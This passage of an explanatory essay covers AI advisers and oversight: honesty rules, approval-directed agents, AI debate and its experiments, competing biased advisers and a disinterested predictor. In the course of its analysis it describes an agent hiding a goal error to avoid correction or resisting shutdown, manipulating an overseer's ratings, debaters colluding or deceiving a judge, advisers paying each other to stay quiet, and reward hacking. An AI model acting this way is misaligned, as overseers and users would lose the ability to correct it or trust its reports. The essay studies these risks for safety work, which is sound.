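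- question how the user is making a decision if the stakes are unusually high, for instance by asking whether he should decide alone or so quickly;
- point out biases as things anyone in his position might have;
- raise ethical considerations openly, without pretending that they answer his question;
- disagree directly, give its reason and move on.

If the user still disagrees, the AI should help him anyway, unless this would break its rules against causing harm.

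In one of Forethought's scenarios, a senator's aide asks which health bills would be easiest to pass and most popular at home. The AI should answer, then mention separately that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously even though it wouldn't help the senator politically. In another scenario, an executive at an AI company wants help justifying a small computing budget for safety research. The AI should say that it disagrees, then help him explain the decision honestly. When Forethought tried its scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the models often gave detailed answers without questioning how the person was deciding.

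Under these rules, the doctor would report 0.7, say that she thinks the patient is giving the trials too little weight, and accept his choice. This is good advice for most cases, but the draft also tells the AI to hold back a consideration if the user is likely to find it preachy or irrelevant, which could undermine the rest. Users would then hear less of what they don't want to hear, which is close to the bias that Luo and colleagues found. It would be safer to let the user's likely reaction affect how the AI raises an important point, but not whether it does.

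Forethought asks for honesty but leaves much to the AI's judgement. A stricter rule would forbid an adviser ever to say anything she believes to be false. There are serious arguments against such a rule:

- An honest report can leave the listener with a less accurate belief. The patient ends up at 0.58 after hearing the truth and at 0.64 after hearing the exaggeration, and the true figure is 0.7.
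- If explanation fails, the rule costs him 10 in expected value, and in an emergency there may be no time to explain.
- The rule does not stop an adviser from misleading people with true statements, as when the doctor shows only the favourable trial.

The last of these is a reason to broaden the rule. An adviser should also not leave out evidence in order to create a belief she thinks is false. The broader rule is harder to enforce, because every summary leaves something out and someone has to judge why.

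The first two arguments assume that the adviser shares the listener's values and knows how he misreads evidence. If a rule could stop both helpful and harmful exaggeration, people would lose 10 in each case like the well-meaning doctor's and save 20 in each case like the paid doctor's. Allowing exaggeration would therefore be worthwhile only if the helpful kind were more than twice as common as the harmful kind. Even then, people would learn to discount what advisers tell them.

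A strict rule against exaggerating seems right for AI systems in particular. One model may advise millions of people, so a habit of exaggerating would soon become known, and its honest reports would lose their value. The model also can't be sure how a given user weighs its advice, and it may be wrong about what is good for them. Under this rule, some patients will turn down treatments that would have helped them, but that loss is smaller than the loss from not being able to take any AI adviser at its word.

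## Can approval or competing advisers protect a decision-maker who cannot check the advice?

Trust regions and caps can limit the harm from bad advice, but they don't help the decision-maker identify it. An honesty rule also depends on someone noticing when an adviser breaks it. Some researchers would therefore change the delegate's goal, and others would have a second adviser look for the first one's mistakes.

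### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building "approval-directed" agents. Before each action, such an agent goes through three steps:

1. It lists the actions it could take.
2. For each one, it estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that its overseer would give if she understood the situation and had a few hours to think.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

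The overseer is the decision-maker and the agent is her delegate. She rarely has to rate anything, because the agent predicts the rating she would give.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to keep a company healthy but mistakenly gives it the goal of raising this year's reported profits. The agent then has a reason to hide the mistake, because the developer would correct it and reported profits would fall. An approval-directed agent has no stake in the profits and hides something only if it expects the overseer, on reflection, to rate hiding it highly. It also has no reason of its own to resist shutdown or changes to its design.

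Misdescribing the overseer may also do less damage than misdescribing a goal. If the agent wrongly assumes its overseer is bored and rates plans carelessly, it does careless work, which she would soon notice.

The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If she instead rates the detour 0.999 either way, because it wastes only a few minutes, the agent takes the detour.

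An approval-directed agent performs only as well as the weaker player, whether that is the agent or its overseer. If it is far better at chess than its overseer, it still plays moves that look good to her, so it passes up a brilliant sacrifice that she would rate as a blunder.

Christiano's remedy is to help the overseer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) discusses a related method called amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has an AI system answer those, and combines the answers. An overseer who has to rate a plan for a factory could ask copies of the agent whether the site floods and whether the budget adds up. Her rating then reflects more than she could have learned alone. Developers can train the next agent to predict these better ratings, and that agent can give her better help.

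This works only if the overseer can combine the answers correctly. Christiano's largest concern was related. He worried that the overseer might approve of every small step an agent takes, even though the steps together amount to something she would not approve of.

### Could the agent manipulate the ratings?

One objection is that the agent could get high ratings by changing the overseer's mind, for example by brainwashing her with an argument. Suppose the ratings are as follows.

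| Who gives the rating | Leaving her alone | Manipulating her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer as she is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The overseer after manipulation | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximises the rating it actually receives manipulates her, because that earns 1.0 rather than 0.8. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent instead chooses the action with the higher expected rating, given its beliefs about who will be doing the rating. If it thinks it will manipulate her with probability *p*, the expected rating is 0.8 − 0.6*p* for leaving her alone and 0.1 + 0.9*p* for manipulating her.

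Manipulation is therefore the agent's better option only if *p* is above about 0.47. Whether the agent expects to manipulate her or to leave her alone, its expectation is self-fulfilling.

To rule out the second case, Christiano suggested defining the rating as the one the overseer would give if the agent had not taken the action, so that only the first row counts. He also suggested making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, though an agent could still reach a bad result through many small steps that each look harmless.

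"On reflection" also needs a time limit. Someone who thought about a question for centuries might come to care about very different things, so a few hours is a safer standard.

None of this helps when the overseer can't see a plan's faults. If she would rate a sound plan 0.7 and a dangerous one 0.9, the agent picks the dangerous one without any wish to deceive her, so she needs someone to point out the fault.

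### Two advisers before a judge

In *Advisor games*, Christiano gives the decision-maker two advisers, a friendly one who wants her to do well and an adversarial one who wants her to do badly. Each proposes a decision, such as a diagnosis. She doesn't know which adviser is which, but she can question both before she picks a proposal. She and the friendly adviser succeed if she does well however the adversarial adviser behaves.

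Christiano points out a serious flaw in this test. The judge could learn that one algorithm usually gives the right diagnosis, and then merely work out which adviser is running it. This would protect her from an adviser who lies about the algorithm's output, but not from errors in the algorithm. He suggests several changes, such as not telling the judge which algorithms have worked in the past, but finds none of them very satisfactory.

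In debate, as Irving and colleagues define it, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. Each is trained only to win, so the method doesn't require either adviser to be friendly. They may give the same answer, which means neither has to defend a falsehood.

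For example, one system says that the judge should go to Alaska on holiday and the other says Bali. The first argues that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument about the two places, which two strong opponents have chosen because they think it decides the matter.

### How a weak judge can settle a large question

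Suppose an accountant gives a total for 1,024 invoices, an auditor says it is wrong, and a director with little time has to decide who is right.

The accountant states separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512, and the director checks that they add up to the figure he gave. If that figure is false, at least one of the two totals is also false. The auditor points out a false total, and the accountant splits that half in the same way. They repeat this, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the director reads.

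If the accountant lied, the auditor can always trace the lie to an invoice that disproves it. If he told the truth, every subtotal is correct and the last invoice confirms his claim. The director has done ten additions and read one invoice, and a million invoices would take 20 rounds.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take astronomically long.

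*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with fewer rounds, called cross-examination. The accountant writes out every subtotal at once, and the auditor points to one that doesn't follow from the numbers below it. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the transcript, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The proof assumes that the auditor can find any error and that the judge never misreads a bit.

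### When refuting a lie is harder than telling it

Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This is true of the invoices, because a false total always leaves a false invoice that the director can recognise. *AI safety via debate* itself lists many ways in which other questions may differ:

- *The judge may already believe the lie.* People tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion, so a correct refutation may not move them.
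- *Every step may be plausible although the whole is not.* Say an adviser forecasts ten bad years for a company, each with a 30% chance. The judge finds nothing wrong with any single year, but if the years are independent, the chance of all ten is about six in a million.
- *The argument may depend on concepts the judge doesn't have.* She can sometimes check the logic without them, but much human reasoning is too informal for that.
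- *The liar may be much more capable than its opponent.* Developers can avoid this by having a system debate a copy of itself.
- *The debaters may collude.* A reward for both whenever both seem honest would invite them to agree on the same lie.

Debate theorists also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain an error that the honest debater cannot locate. The auditor may be sure the total is wrong and still not know which half contains the error.

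### What the experiments found

*AI safety via debate* reports an early test of debate that used images instead of language. Two programs debated the identity of a handwritten digit that a third program, the judge, could not see. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it named at the start. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and could choose which pixels to reveal but not alter them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won for 88.9% of digits, even though its opponent could pick whichever false digit worked best. That figure fell to 74.4% when the opponent could switch to a different false digit during the game.

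By 2024, experiments with language models had shown that debate helps a judge when the debaters can quote a text she can't see. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate often helped little or not at all. Many of these experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the harder case, where the judge sees everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

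| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique was about as useful as a full debate.

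Rebuttals may matter more in training, where a model learns to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with an answer alone, with an answer and a critique, and with an answer, a critique and a rebuttal. When the judge was deliberately weakened, each extra turn led to more accurate models. With all three turns, the models were nearly as accurate as those trained with a normal judge and no rebuttal.

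Human judges have mostly done better with debate than with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technical topics and recruited 507 people as judges. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a specific question. The table shows how often the human and language-model judges were right when the language-model judges were given no particular beliefs beforehand.

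| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Consultancy left people about where they started, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The human result is weaker than it looks, because these judges began below 50%, where random guessing would also have improved their accuracy, and the percentages imply a group of only about 90 people. Another group provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate, and discussing the question with one another afterwards did not raise it further. Combining separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence worked best, with 65.3% of group decisions correct.

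In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges against the truth. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. This moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

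Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one language model, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and such training would reward any trick that works. AI systems can already out-persuade expert human debaters.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may not have caused this difference, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, which may have been easier.

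### Advisers with different biases

In a debate, the rules make the advisers compete. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when advisers who each pursue their own aims will still serve the user. The condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities equals the user's utility, apart from a constant, so no single adviser's utility has to be close to the user's.

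Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems with ties to drug companies. Suppose each system cares about the patient, but the one tied to drug A's maker gains an extra 30 when the doctor prescribes A, and the one tied to drug B's maker gains an extra 10 when she prescribes B.

| Prescription | Value to the patient | A's adviser | B's adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug A | 50 | 80 | 50 |
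| Drug B | 55 | 55 | 65 |

One quarter of the first adviser's utility plus three quarters of the second's is 57.5 for drug A and 62.5 for drug B. Each sum is 7.5 above that drug's value to the patient, so the condition holds.

Suppose the advisers' answers lead the doctor to prescribe the worse drug to some patients. The patients' average is then lower than it could be, and so is the weighted average of the advisers' utilities. At least one adviser would therefore gain if the doctor knew the truth, and that adviser can inform her alone by telling her everything relevant. So she cannot stay misinformed in equilibrium.

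Collina and colleagues prove this for advisers who share the same information and commit to how they will answer, as a company does when it releases a fixed model. The proof also requires that the doctor know how each adviser answers, and that a single adviser be able to lead her to the best action. Under somewhat different assumptions, they prove similar results for a user who only tends to pick better options, and for one who tries all the advisers and then relies on the best.

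The protection disappears if the advisers share a bias. Suppose some patients would do best without any drug. Prescribing nothing is worth 57 to these patients but only 47 to each adviser, because both companies want doctors to prescribe something. If the doctor doesn't know that these patients need no drug, she prescribes drug B, which is worth 55 to A's adviser and 65 to B's. Neither adviser has a reason to tell her, because both would do worse if she prescribed nothing. A third adviser tied to an insurer, which gains when the doctor prescribes nothing, would restore the condition.

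Collusion can also defeat it. For the patient in the table, A's adviser gains 25 if the doctor prescribes A instead of B, and B's adviser loses 15. If A's adviser can pay B's adviser 20 to keep quiet, each adviser gains 5 and the patient loses 5. The proof does not cover such deals because it includes only what each adviser would gain by changing its own behaviour.

To see whether suitable averages exist, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate ethical scenarios and films using 100 rewordings of the same instructions. The best weighted average of these ratings matched the target ratings much more closely than any single version did. The same held when they compared language models' answers to opinion polls with individual people's answers. These results are encouraging, but the researchers fitted the averages to known human answers, so the results don't show that real AI systems'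 errors cancel out on questions where nobody knows the answer. Systems trained on similar data may well share their errors.

Economists had found a similar pattern for cheap talk. In 2001, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied a decision-maker who hears from two fully informed experts in turn. He gains nothing by consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but he always does better by consulting both if their biases are opposite.

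The dose example shows how the two results are related. If one doctor wants every dose to be *b* too high and another wants it *b* too low, the average of their payoffs is

−½(θ + *b* − *a*)² − ½(θ − *b* − *a*)² = −(θ − *a*)² − *b*²

This is the patient's own payoff minus a constant, so the condition holds exactly. If the biases are 0.05 and 0.10, every weighted average still favours doses that are too high. However, the experts in Krishna and Morgan's model cannot commit to a rule for what they will say. Even if their biases are opposite, the decision-maker does not learn everything by hearing each expert once, but can with a further round of rebuttal.

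### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

Competition is unnecessary if an adviser doesn't care what the decision-maker does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for such a system. The paper distinguishes predicting what will happen, including what other agents will do, from choosing predictions to influence what happens.

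Ordinary training can blur this distinction. Suppose a bank is in slight trouble and an AI system publishes a forecast that the bank will fail. Customers read it and withdraw their money, so the bank fails. If the developers then reward the system because its forecast came true, they teach it to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Rewarding answers that users like has a similar effect.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore never train the predictor on the consequences of its own published answers. They would train it only to assign statements consistent probabilities that fit the data. It may still predict that a forecast would cause a run on the bank, but its training does not reward it for preferring one result to another. If a task requires action, ordinary program code that people can inspect chooses the steps, and the predictor blocks any step to which it assigns too high a probability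 of harm.

A patient could ask such a system how likely each drug is to work and then choose by his own values. He still couldn't check the answer, so he would be relying on how the developers trained the system. Bengio and colleagues call the arguments for the design semi-formal. These arguments assume that the training produces accurate probabilities even for questions unlike those in the data, and that a system can become very capable without developing goals.

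The developers also have to keep consequences out of their own decisions. If a company trains ten predictors and keeps the one whose answers bring in the most customers, it is again selecting for influence, even if none of the predictors learned from its users.
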